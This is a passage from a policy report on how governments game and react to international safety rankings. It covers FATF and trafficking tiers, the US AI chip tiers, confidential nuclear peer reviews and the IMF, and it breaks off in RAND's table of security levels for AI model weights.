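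There is some evidence that outside visits alone lowered self-assessed scores. Tsai and Turbat found that these scores fell between 2016 and 2017, before the questionnaire changed. They suggest that governments may have become more careful once they expected experts to check, or may have learned from the first evaluations what the standards meant. A lack of money for health security could also have lowered some scores.

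### Why laws are a better buy than safety

A government can game a grade without lying. Suppose an AI safety index gives 70 per cent of its weight to paper measures (laws, institutes and signatures on international declarations) and 30 per cent to tested practice, such as whether inspectors find that AI companies protect their models from theft. Each part is scored from 0 to 100.

Suppose a government could use the same sum to raise its paper score by 10 points or its practice score by 4. Practice is harder to improve because the government has to hire testers, gain access to companies and make them fix what the testers find. Spending the money on paper adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 points to the overall score, while spending it on practice adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. A minister who wants a better grade will spend it on paper, even if spending it on practice would prevent more harm.

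The ranker could change this by changing the weights. If *w* is the share of the weight on paper measures, a unit of money adds 10*w* points when spent on paper measures and 4(1 − *w*) when spent on practice. The two are equal when 10*w* = 4 − 4*w*, so *w* = 4/14, or about 0.29. Spending on practice adds more points only when *w* is below that.

| Weight on paper measures | Points gained by spending on paper | Points gained by spending on practice |
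|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Even if an index weighted the two parts equally, a government would gain two and a half times as much from improving paper measures as from improving practice. The threshold depends on the invented costs, and would be 50 per cent if practice cost the same to improve as paper measures. The Beijing AI safety index mostly counts paper measures, so it is probably well above any realistic threshold.

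The example leaves out the limit on how much paper measures can raise a grade. A country with 60 points for paper would reach 100 after spending four units of money, and then only better practice could raise its grade. New laws may also make later improvements cheaper, for instance by giving inspectors the right to enter a company. Paper compliance could therefore be a first step toward better practice in some countries. But a government content with its grade at that point has no reason to go further, and a ranker that keeps adding documents to its checklist would let governments keep raising their grades through paper measures.

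Putting more weight on practice also has drawbacks. Anyone can look up a law from abroad, but a ranker needs a government's or company's cooperation to test what it does in practice. The extra weight also gives governments and companies more reason to prepare for the particular tests the ranker uses.

### Which defences work?

Outside assessment has the best evidence behind it. In the health scores, evaluators often give countries lower marks than governments give themselves, and governments marked themselves lower after outside evaluations began. This is good evidence that outside checks make grades more accurate, but it does not prove that they make countries safer. The evaluators also visited only countries that invited them, so the governments with the most to hide could have opted out. Clear questions with a few well-described levels probably help too, and cost much less than a visit.

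Publishing the data has a more mixed record. It lets outsiders repeat the calculations and compare a grade with other evidence, as Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett did. But the tampering with China's score came to light because staff reported it nearly three years after publication. An outsider would have struggled to spot one of the changes, because legal experts disagreed about how to score the relevant Chinese law. Publishing every late change and the reason for it would help more than publishing only the final figures. Machen and colleagues recommended regular independent audits and access to the underlying data for outside researchers.

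Rotating the indicators is mostly a theoretical defence. If a ranker drew each year's measures from a larger pool, a government could not prepare only for the ones it expected. Nobody seems to have tested this on a ranking of countries. It would also make grades harder to compare from year to year, which would weaken a large part of what gives them influence. Rotation could also make it easier for rankers to manipulate the grades. Djankov's early change of method hurt Azerbaijan, and no written rule prevented it. A ranker that rotates its indicators should therefore fix the pool and the selection method before seeing any results.

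The case for separating rankers from funders rests on the conflicts of interest that arose without it. The World Bank graded governments while asking some of them for capital and selling others advice on how to improve their grades. Most employees interviewed by the investigators raised the conflict over advice. The State Department had a similar conflict when it upgraded countries that mattered to American diplomacy. There is no good comparison of independent and dependent rankers to show how much separation would help, and an independent institute's donors may also have favourites.

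Separation would probably not have protected Azerbaijan, since the investigators attributed its lower score to Djankov's distrust of its government and did not identify a financial motive. Written rules and protection for staff might have prevented the change. Many employees told the investigators that they had feared losing their jobs if they objected, and the team did not take its concerns to the department's managers until Djankov had left the Bank. The investigators also suggested keeping draft ranks within the team until the report was final, which would have stopped Kim's aides from learning that China's rank was about to fall.

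## When does a bad grade cause resentment instead of reform?

Some governments respond to a bad grade by attacking it. When the US State Department put Russia in the lowest tier of its human trafficking ranking in 2013, a Russian official said the country would never follow instructions drawn up abroad. Research on public criticism of governments suggests that such defiance is most likely when the critic is a rival and citizens see the criticism as an attack on their nation. But a government can resent a grade and still make the reforms, as Pakistan did when the FATF grey list threatened its access to foreign money.

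### What governments did after public criticism

Most of this research is about human rights, because campaigners have long tried to stop abuses by "naming and shaming" the governments responsible. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded criticism from Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at the following year's political terror, which includes killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, and at violations of political rights, such as unfair elections. Her model accounted for earlier abuses, wealth, population, war and whether the country was a democracy.

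Governments rarely reduced political terror after criticism. Countries that Amnesty criticised more often had slightly more terror the next year, and when she combined all three sources, torture and disappearances rose most clearly. Political rights often improved. The improvement was not statistically significant in her main model but was clearer in some of her other tests. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of only about 0.06 points on a terror scale from 0 to 8, which was also not significant. Her results are therefore better evidence that criticism seldom stopped violence than that it caused more.

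Hafner-Burton suggests that a leader can more easily hold an election or pass a law than control every police officer and prison guard. Some leaders also use violence to keep a reform from weakening their hold on power. Zimbabwe held a presidential election in 2008, but attacks on the opposition led its candidate, Morgan Tsvangirai, to withdraw from the second round.

Critics may also speak up when they see a country getting worse, which would make criticism look harmful even if it had no effect. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with factors that should predict criticism but not abuse, such as the size of a country's armed forces. The results pointed the same way, but she advised particular caution about the results on terror because the factors predicted criticism only weakly. A large army might also make repression easier, which would undermine the correction.

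*Shame on You* (Franklin, 2008) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. It found that governments used less repression against later challenges after foreign or domestic criticism. Hafner-Burton found more terror after criticism in the Americas too, so region alone does not explain the disagreement. But she used one score per country per year, which could hide a brief improvement, while Franklin looked at how governments treated individual challenges.

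### Criticism from friends and rivals

The UN's Universal Periodic Review shows how much the identity of the critic matters. Since 2008, governments have taken turns publicly reviewing each other's human rights records. The government under review presents a report, receives recommendations from the others, and must then declare which ones it accepts. The reviewers do not give an overall grade.

The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. Governments accepted 96 per cent of the mildest ones, which offered praise or asked for very little, but only 56 per cent of those that demanded a specific change. Reviewers were gentler with military allies and with countries that voted the same way at the UN. At Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke congratulated the government, which an uprising overthrew less than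 three years later.

Governments received less criticism from friends but were more likely to accept it. Comparing recommendations on similar subjects and of similar severity, Terman and Voeten found that a government was about six percentage points more likely to accept one from a country whose UN voting was one standard deviation closer to its own. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. Governments were also more likely to accept recommendations from countries that sold them arms, but the results for aid donors were mixed. Terman and Voeten's explanation is that criticising a friend puts a useful relationship at risk, so the friend probably means it.

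Governments do not always carry out the recommendations they accept. UPR Info, a non-profit organisation that tracks the reviews, found that about halfway to their next review, governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Governments probably accept many things they already planned to do. Diplomats from friendly countries may also know in advance which requests a government will accept, which would make friendship look more persuasive than it is.

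In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman argues that leaders criticised by a rival country can win support at home by defying it. The rival may gain from damaging the target's reputation even if the target changes nothing, so it has little reason to be tactful. As a result, governments criticise one another most often where criticism is least likely to work.

Terman's main example is Uganda's anti-homosexuality bill of 2009, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western governments condemned the bill and some suspended aid, but many Ugandans came to see it as a symbol of national sovereignty, and politicians gained by supporting it. A court annulled the resulting law on procedural grounds in 2014, and parliament passed a similar one in 2023. The bill had strong support in Uganda from the start, so it might have passed without any foreign criticism. In *State shaming often ineffective*,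 an interview published by Stanford University's research centre CISAC, she adds that criticism also fails when the target does not accept the standard behind it.

### How citizens react to criticism of their country

A bad grade can increase domestic pressure for reform only if citizens believe it and blame their government. Several researchers have tested this by showing people different versions of a news item and then asking everyone the same questions.

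For *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 people in China online in 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China, another read the same criticism from the African Union, and a third read nothing. The American criticism made people about 6.6 percentage points less likely to agree that women's rights in China were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for better rights. The African Union's criticism had no clear effect.

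The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. It disappeared after people read another sentence, in which the American spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people. This suggests that a ranker could reduce resentment by criticising a government's policy rather than the country. But the same people had already answered the question once, so some may have changed their answers because they reconsidered, not because of the added sentence.

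Chinese officials seem to have used this reaction. Gruffydd-Jones found at least 228 cases between 1979 and 2011 in which the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported foreign pressure over human rights. Most of the pressure it chose to report came from the United States, especially when relations were tense. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* found that President Obama's 2011 meeting with the exiled Tibetan leader made Chinese people more likely to believe their country was democratic.

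One weakness of these experiments is that people outside a survey can choose what to read. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in 2021 which of three articles they would like to read. About a third chose one in which the United States condemned China's response to COVID-19. He then randomly assigned each person to read either an article containing that criticism or one about monster films.

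The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, who tended to be more nationalist, it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8 points. But it did not change their opinion of how China had handled COVID-19, and it raised their support for independent inquiries into the early response by 5 to 6 points. A backlash may also depend on publicity, since many of those who would react badly would not seek out the criticism but would see a ranking on the front page.

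In *International rankings and public opinion*, Efrat and Yair (2022) separated the effect of a grade from the effect of criticism. They told all 1,135 Israeli participants that the United States had criticised Israel for not doing enough against human trafficking. Some also read that the State Department had moved Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2, as it had in 2021, and others read, falsely, that Israel had fallen to Tier 3. The participants then said whether Israel should invest more in fighting trafficking, even at the expense of fighting other crimes.

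| What participants read | Share who wanted more investment |
|---|---|
| American criticism, no tier | 46.0% |
| Criticism and a fall to Tier 2 | 45.4% |
| Criticism and a fall to Tier 3 | 37.0% |

The nine-point fall for Tier 3 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and Efrat and Yair had predicted the opposite, so the experiment needs repeating. The backlash almost vanished when people also read that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan had the same grade. Perhaps sharing the grade made it seem less like an insult.

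Israelis generally like the United States, so a bad grade can cause resentment even when it comes from a friendly country. Israeli officials had reacted very differently to a real Tier 3 grade in 2001, when they increased investigations, raided brothels and gave victims more help. Officials have to deal with American diplomats and may lose their jobs over a bad grade, while most voters don't have these worries.

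Citizens may also believe only the grades they like. Cavari, Efrat and Yair (2024), in *Do international rankings affect public opinion?*, showed 4,016 Israelis an invented ranking that placed their country either 14th or 78th in the world on human rights or the environment. People shown the high rank rated their country's record 0.09 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people shown the low rank. But the low rank did not make people more critical than they had been when asked a similar question beforehand.

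On human rights, people were slightly more positive after reading about the low rank. This could be a backlash or a result of the different wording of the earlier question. It made no difference whether the ranking supposedly came from the American government, the OECD or a campaign group. The high rank also slightly reduced support for further government action, so a high AI safety ranking could make a country's voters less worried about the issue.

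In other experiments, criticism worked as intended. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, for instance, found that foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of keeping to the Paris climate agreement. Criticism therefore does not always cause backlash. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that people answered minutes after reading a short text, and none of it shows how governments responded.

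### Do grades move powerful states?

Powerful states have sometimes changed their laws after a bad grade. FATF put Russia on its first blacklist in 2000. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. The State Department put Russia in Tier 3 for trafficking in 2001 and 2002, and Russia made trafficking a crime in December 2003. A UN treaty that Russia had signed also required the trafficking law. At the time, Moscow was seeking closer ties with Western countries and wanted to join their institutions.

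By 2013 relations were much worse. For later disputes, the table compares the complaints of Russia, China and Pakistan with the reasons the rankers gave.

| Decision | Ranker's stated grounds | Government's complaint | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia moved to Tier 3, 2013 | No national system for identifying trafficking victims, and little help for them | Washington graded countries according to its political sympathies | Made few of the changes, and was still in Tier 3 in 2025 |
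| China moved to Tier 3, 2013 | Forced labour in state camps and incomplete laws | The judgement was one-sided and arbitrary | Abolished "re-education through labour" that December |
| China returned to Tier 3, 2017 | Official complicity, including the use of North Korean forced labour | The United States had no right to judge others by its own domestic law | Greatly expanded detention and labour programmes in Xinjiang |
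| Pakistan put on the grey list, 2018 | Failure to stop terrorist groups from raising money | Rivals were using FATF for political ends | Passed laws, convicted militant leaders and left the list in 2022 |
| Russia suspended from FATF, 2023 | The war in Ukraine violated FATF's core principles | The decision was political and outside FATF's mandate | Said it would keep applying the standards, and lobbied against being listed |

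The State Department's downgrade of China in its 2013 trafficking report may have added a little pressure to abolish re-education through labour, but it cannot have started the reform. In January 2013, five months before the downgrade, Chinese officials announced plans to stop using the system. They were responding to anger at home, especially over Tang Hui, whom the authorities had sent to a camp after she demanded harsher punishment for the men who had forced her young daughter into prostitution. The reform may still look like a success for the report, since the State Department moved China back up to the watch list in 2014.

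China and Russia also lost little from a Tier 3 grade, because neither received much American aid. Their complaints of bias are hard to dismiss entirely, because the State Department has raised other countries' grades when it suited American diplomacy. But bias in the grading of Malaysia or Cuba would not weaken the evidence of forced labour in Xinjiang.

China cares about its reputation. ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* includes the argument that Chinese leaders point to respect from abroad as a substitute for winning elections, and so work hard to suppress foreign criticism. Gruffydd-Jones recounts that in September 1993, China released its best-known dissident, Wei Jingsheng, nine days before the vote on who would host the 2000 Olympics. Beijing lost narrowly, and the police detained Wei again the following April. China made the concession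 when it wanted something from its critics and withdrew it after the vote.

FATF's dispute with Russia was mainly about the invasion of Ukraine, not a grade. FATF barred Russia from leadership roles after the invasion in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended Russia, the first member it had ever suspended. Inspectors had given Russia fairly good marks in 2019, and FATF did not claim that Russia's controls on money laundering had since collapsed. The complaint that the suspension was political therefore has some force, although FATF could reasonably argue that a country waging such a war should not help run an organisation that protects the financial system.

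Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but the members, who decide by consensus, have not agreed. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that their defence and energy deals could suffer if they did not help block a listing. A powerful state can fight a grade by pressuring the countries that award it. Russia still belongs to FATF's regional sister body for Eurasia, so its suspension from FATF did not end all technical contact.

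Pakistan's complaint also had some basis. In 2021, when Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its action plan, its foreign minister asked whether FATF was a technical body or a political one. Weeks later, Indian media quoted India's foreign minister telling members of his party that their government had helped keep Pakistan on the list. But the last item, which required Pakistan to investigate and prosecute leaders of terrorist groups that the UN had listed, was serious.

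Pakistan did much of what FATF asked. In 2020 its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. In 2022 they convicted Sajid Mir, a suspected planner of the 2008 Mumbai attacks, whom Pakistani officials had earlier described as dead. Pakistan considered the process unfair but had strong reasons to comply, because it depended on loans from the International Monetary Fund and needed access to foreign banks.

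### Three tiers for AI chips

The United States briefly sorted the world's countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. The Biden administration published the rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, which could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none. More than 100 countries were in between.

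The rule capped sales to each middle-tier country at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security requirements could buy more. A government could also roughly double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The Commerce Department cited factors such as a country's safeguards against chip diversion, but it published no scores, so a government could not tell exactly why it was in the middle tier or how to move up.

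The rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. The middle tier also included Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India, and its EU members included Poland, the Baltic states and several other NATO allies. On the day the administration announced the rule, two senior members of the European Commission said they were concerned and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish and Swiss officials objected and sought better terms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that middle-tier countries would worry about their supply of American chips and might turn to China.

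The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". This is unusually direct evidence that a government believed public tiers harmed its relations with other countries. But the administration may have withdrawn the rule mainly to sell more chips. American chip companies had lobbied hard against it, and Trump was in the Gulf that week to promote technology deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-tier countries.

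The government has since relied on deals with individual countries and on rules for particular chips and customers. In January 2026 it began considering sales of some powerful Nvidia chips to China case by case. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That rule depends on who uses the chips and does not rank every country.

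The chip tiers limited exports and did not grade safety, so Poland's place in the middle tier did not mean that anyone had found its AI systems dangerous. Polish officials could have objected just as strongly to an export limit without tiers. The rule also ended too soon to show whether governments would have tightened their controls to move up. But the episode does show that allies may resent a middle grade when similar countries get a better one, and that the country giving the grades may then find them hard to defend. The middle-tier allies mostly responded by negotiating, which fits Terman's argument that friends have a relationship to protect.

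### When resentment is likely

Resentment is most likely when the ranker is a rival of the country it grades. The Chinese experiments and the UN reviews both support this. But a neutral ranker would not remove the problem. The African Union's criticism caused no backlash in China, but it did not persuade anyone either, and Israelis dismissed bad rankings no matter who gave them.

Resentment is also more likely when a grade seems to condemn a whole nation or its way of life. Snyder (2019), a political scientist, expects a backlash when outsiders appear to condemn local social practices. Grades for AI safety may cause less resentment than grades for human rights, because few people feel their identity depends on how companies test models. But many governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national prestige, and a low grade could easily look like an attempt to hold a country back. A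 grade for a particular practice, such as how well AI companies protect their models from theft, would probably cause less offence than a grade for the country.

Unclear criteria make resentment more likely, because a government that cannot see how to improve its grade has little to gain by trying. Pakistan could leave FATF's grey list by completing 27 tasks and a shorter set that FATF added later. The middle-tier countries in the chip rule had no comparable list of tasks.

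Whether resentment prevents reform seems to depend largely on what a government stands to lose. Pakistan needed foreign finance and Russia in 2000 wanted to join Western institutions, but neither Russia nor China had much to gain from a better trafficking grade after 2013. A ranker with enough power could therefore force a resentful government to pass an AI safety law, but it would have much more trouble forcing it to report an accident nobody else knew about.

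## What do confidential reviews achieve?

A government or company may admit more to reviewers who promise not to publish what they find. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants on that basis since the early 1980s, and the plants have become far more reliable, though a strong regulator was also pushing them to improve. But outsiders cannot tell a demanding confidential review from a lenient one. Some security findings also need to stay secret because they would help a thief, but many useful facts about a country's AI security would not.

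### How American nuclear operators grade one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. The fullest public account of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry after the 2010 spill.

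A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. They watch staff at work and test control-room crews on a simulator. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they encourage plants to tick boxes. The company has to reply with a plan for fixing each weakness, and later teams check whether the plan worked.

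Each plant also gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a 5 means that the plant's margin of safety is substantially reduced. The team gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive. Once a year, INPO's president takes the chief executives of all the operators into a private room and shows them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, in front of all the guests. The system therefore has tiers and public praise, but only fellow executives see who did badly.

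A bad grade also costs an operator money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures the operators against plant damage and loss of power, charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. It can read the grades at INPO's office but cannot take copies. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and by the time of the oil-spill inquiry none had tried to leave INPO. The insurer can therefore put financial pressure on operators using grades that investors and journalists never see.

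GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that inspectors from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had to read INPO's report on their plant but could not keep it or use it as a basis for regulatory action. Federal law still requires operators to report serious defects to the NRC, including any found in a confidential review, and INPO must make sure that they do.

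INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make staff less open with inspectors. They also expected companies to become defensive and aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. These predictions are plausible, but they come from an organisation that wanted to keep its reports private.

INPO has been willing to act against a member. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and letters, with little result, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case gave INPO a reputation for toughness, but private pressure alone had failed for more than two years, and the plant shut down only when the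 regulator ordered it to.

### Did the reviews make plants safer?

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent and most had no such shutdowns, according to INPO. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) covers the first part of this improvement. It follows 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991 and estimates the risk that a running reactor would have to shut down unexpectedly, using the kind of model that Kelley and Simmons later used for trafficking laws. These shutdowns usually begin with a fault, and the sudden stop strains the equipment. The average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980 to 1985 than in the years before the accident, and 49 per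 cent lower in 1986 to 1991.

Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Progress also sped up in the second half of the 1980s. If plants had only been learning from experience, their progress should have slowed as they aged. Both patterns fit the idea that someone was putting pressure on poor performers.

The study cannot show whether INPO caused that. After the accident, the NRC also inspected plants more closely, demanded better training and control rooms, and kept several plants shut for years. Every operator had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the operators' own staff.

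Fewer shutdowns do not guarantee safety, either. Before 1979, the reactor with the lowest risk in the study was Three Mile Island Unit 1. It had the same valve flaw that contributed to the 1979 accident at Unit 2, but the flaw had not shown up in its record.

INPO's inspections also missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 the plant found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, which helps to prevent a release of radiation. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. A task force concluded that the regulator, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew from earlier cases, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. INPO, which by then had been inspecting plants for two decades, responded by having managers at every plant study the case, and its teams checked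 what each plant had done.

### A good review or a cosy one?

In 2010, between 80 and 90 per cent of American plants had a grade of 1 or 2. INPO had said in 2007 that the number with these grades had stayed roughly constant even though its standards had risen substantially. That may be true, but lenient grading could produce the same figures, and outsiders can't read the reports to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial.

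Outsiders got one chance to check, in 1993, when the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's reports on 56 plants with the NRC's public ratings and found many differences. At Davis-Besse, it found that the public rating omitted three of INPO's five criticisms and contradicted the other two. NRC (1994) replied that the two assessments of the plant broadly agreed, noting that INPO's was a detailed two-week inspection while its own summarised 12 to 24 months of inspections. But during its review the NRC also discovered that a supervisor who was supposed to read INPO's report had not done so, and that the same thing had happened at other plants. The NRC might not have noticed this if the reports had stayed secret.

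Private reviews can also reduce what the public learns from the regulator. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991. However, about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the operators privately. One of these warnings was about a type of relief valve that could leak and disable a safety system, and people living near the plants could not read it. The NRC had also cut one type of special inspection in 1982, from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work.

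The NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections again, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If he is right, INPO carries out the most thorough check on American reactors, and the public cannot see the results.

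### What the reviews missed before Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work worldwide. Operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. WANO had reviewed Japanese operators before March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

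On the morning of the disaster the plant looked well run, with well-maintained equipment and orderly work spaces (INPO 2012), but assumptions about the tsunami risk were out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that the owner, TEPCO, and the Japanese regulator had paid too little attention to evidence that huge tsunamis struck the area about once every thousand years. Simulations in 2008 suggested that TEPCO had seriously underestimated the risk. TEPCO did not follow them up, and reported them to the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

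WANO's reviewers could have done their job well and still missed this, because their reviews did not cover a plant's design or its plans for emergencies and severe accidents. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) lists these among the subjects that the association then decided to add. Felgate, who was WANO's managing director, ended the presentation by asking the audience to discuss whether WANO had failed.

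WANO also decided to review each plant every four years, examine every member's headquarters and start giving grades. It now makes a follow-up visit after two years. But it did not start publishing its findings. One reform promised more "transparency", which Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) explains as sharing information within the membership. After the worst nuclear accident in 25 years, the operators concluded that they needed stricter private reviews, but outsiders still have no good way to check whether reviews have become stricter.

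A later review in Japan found a problem that a public index would have missed. Managers at the Ohi plant had worked hard to meet the new rules that followed Fukushima. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, reviewers found in 2015 that the resulting changes had made the plant worse at managing safety during shutdowns, and the managers then changed course. A ranking that counted new safety procedures would have raised Ohi's grade while its management of shutdown safety was getting worse. WANO is describing its own success here, so the account deserves some caution.

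Confidentiality does not always produce candour. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its mains and back-up power for 12 minutes. Felgate records that the station manager hid this from the regulator and the company's headquarters.

### Private missions and a public index in nuclear security

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage, so reviewers have to consider whether their reports could help thieves or saboteurs. Since 1996 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, has sent more than 100 advisory missions to countries that asked for one. A team of foreign experts compares the country's laws and practice with international guidance, usually visits some sites, and makes recommendations without giving a grade. The report is confidential unless the government decides otherwise. Canada published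 an edited version of the report on its 2015 mission, which suggests that a government can release a good deal of information without creating a security risk. But most reports stay secret, so researchers cannot tell how many of the recommendations governments have carried out.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative publicly ranked countries in its 2012 Nuclear Security Index, several years before it worked on the health security index. The first edition covered 32 countries that each held at least a kilogram of material usable in a nuclear weapon. Australia came first and North Korea last. Later editions added a ranking for the risk of sabotage.

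The index avoids exposing sites because it does not assess them. It scores a country on facts such as how much material it holds, which treaties it has joined, whether it has an independent regulator, and whether its rules require guards, background checks and protection against cyberattacks. It also considers corruption and political stability. Later editions of this public index gave governments credit for inviting a confidential outside review, such as an IAEA mission.

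Because of this caution, the index can miss bad security at a site with good rules. In July 2012, six months after its first edition, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores much of America's weapons-grade uranium. Investigators found that security cameras had been broken for months and that guards had responded poorly. Confidential oversight by the US energy department had not fixed those problems either.

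Governments reacted to the index much as they have to the AI indices. Australian ministers advertised their country's first place. Pakistani newspapers celebrated in 2014 when their country ranked just above India, while Indian analysts complained that the index treated official secrecy as weak security. In the 2020 edition, Pakistan gained more points than any other country, mainly by adopting new regulations.

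The number of countries with a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2018. The index may have helped, but heads of government were also meeting at a series of nuclear security summits, where many of them promised to give up such material. The last summit was in 2016. The 2020 edition of the index found that progress had slowed, and the 2023 edition found that security was getting worse in many places. The index continued after the summits ended, so the summits were probably the stronger influence.

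### Does publication make reviewers less frank?

The IMF offers some evidence on INPO's claim that publication damages candour. Its economists visit most member countries every year, question officials and write a report on the economy. These reports were secret until the late 1990s. The IMF now publishes most of them, with the government's consent. A government can ask the IMF to cut a passage that could disturb markets or reveal a policy too early, but not just because the passage is critical.

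The Fund's own reviews of this policy did not show a large general loss of frankness, although some staff and officials said that publication had made reports more cautious. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office mostly blamed groupthink and a culture that discouraged dissent for the staff's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. Some senior staff thought that strong disagreement could ruin their careers, and staff were reluctant to challenge the largest member countries. Keeping the reports secret would not have removed any of these pressures.

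Publication may do more harm by making governments less open with the reviewers. In 2013 the same office examined whether countries treated the IMF as a trusted adviser, and found that some officials avoided raising sensitive subjects because they worried about where the information would go. A report can therefore be frank about everything the reviewers know and still leave out the most important problem.

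Harsh labels seem to cause more trouble than critical text. In 2007 the IMF adopted a rule that led its staff to consider whether a country's currency was "fundamentally misaligned". China objected, since its exchange rate was the obvious target. The journalist Paul Blustein, in his 2012 history of the episode, describes how the label held up the Fund's reviews of China. The Fund stopped requiring such labels in 2009 and completed its review of China soon afterwards. China had tolerated the Fund's earlier published reports, which urged it to make its exchange rate more flexible, so its objection was to the label. This is only one case, and it involved a very powerful country.

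Publication also has benefits that confidential reviews lack. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin found in 2008 that emerging economies could borrow more cheaply after they began publishing IMF reports and better data. Borrowing costs fell most where governments had been least open.

### What could a thief learn from an AI security grade?

The best-known scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The researchers identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop. RAND kept the same levels in a shorter playbook later that year.

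| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a company insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
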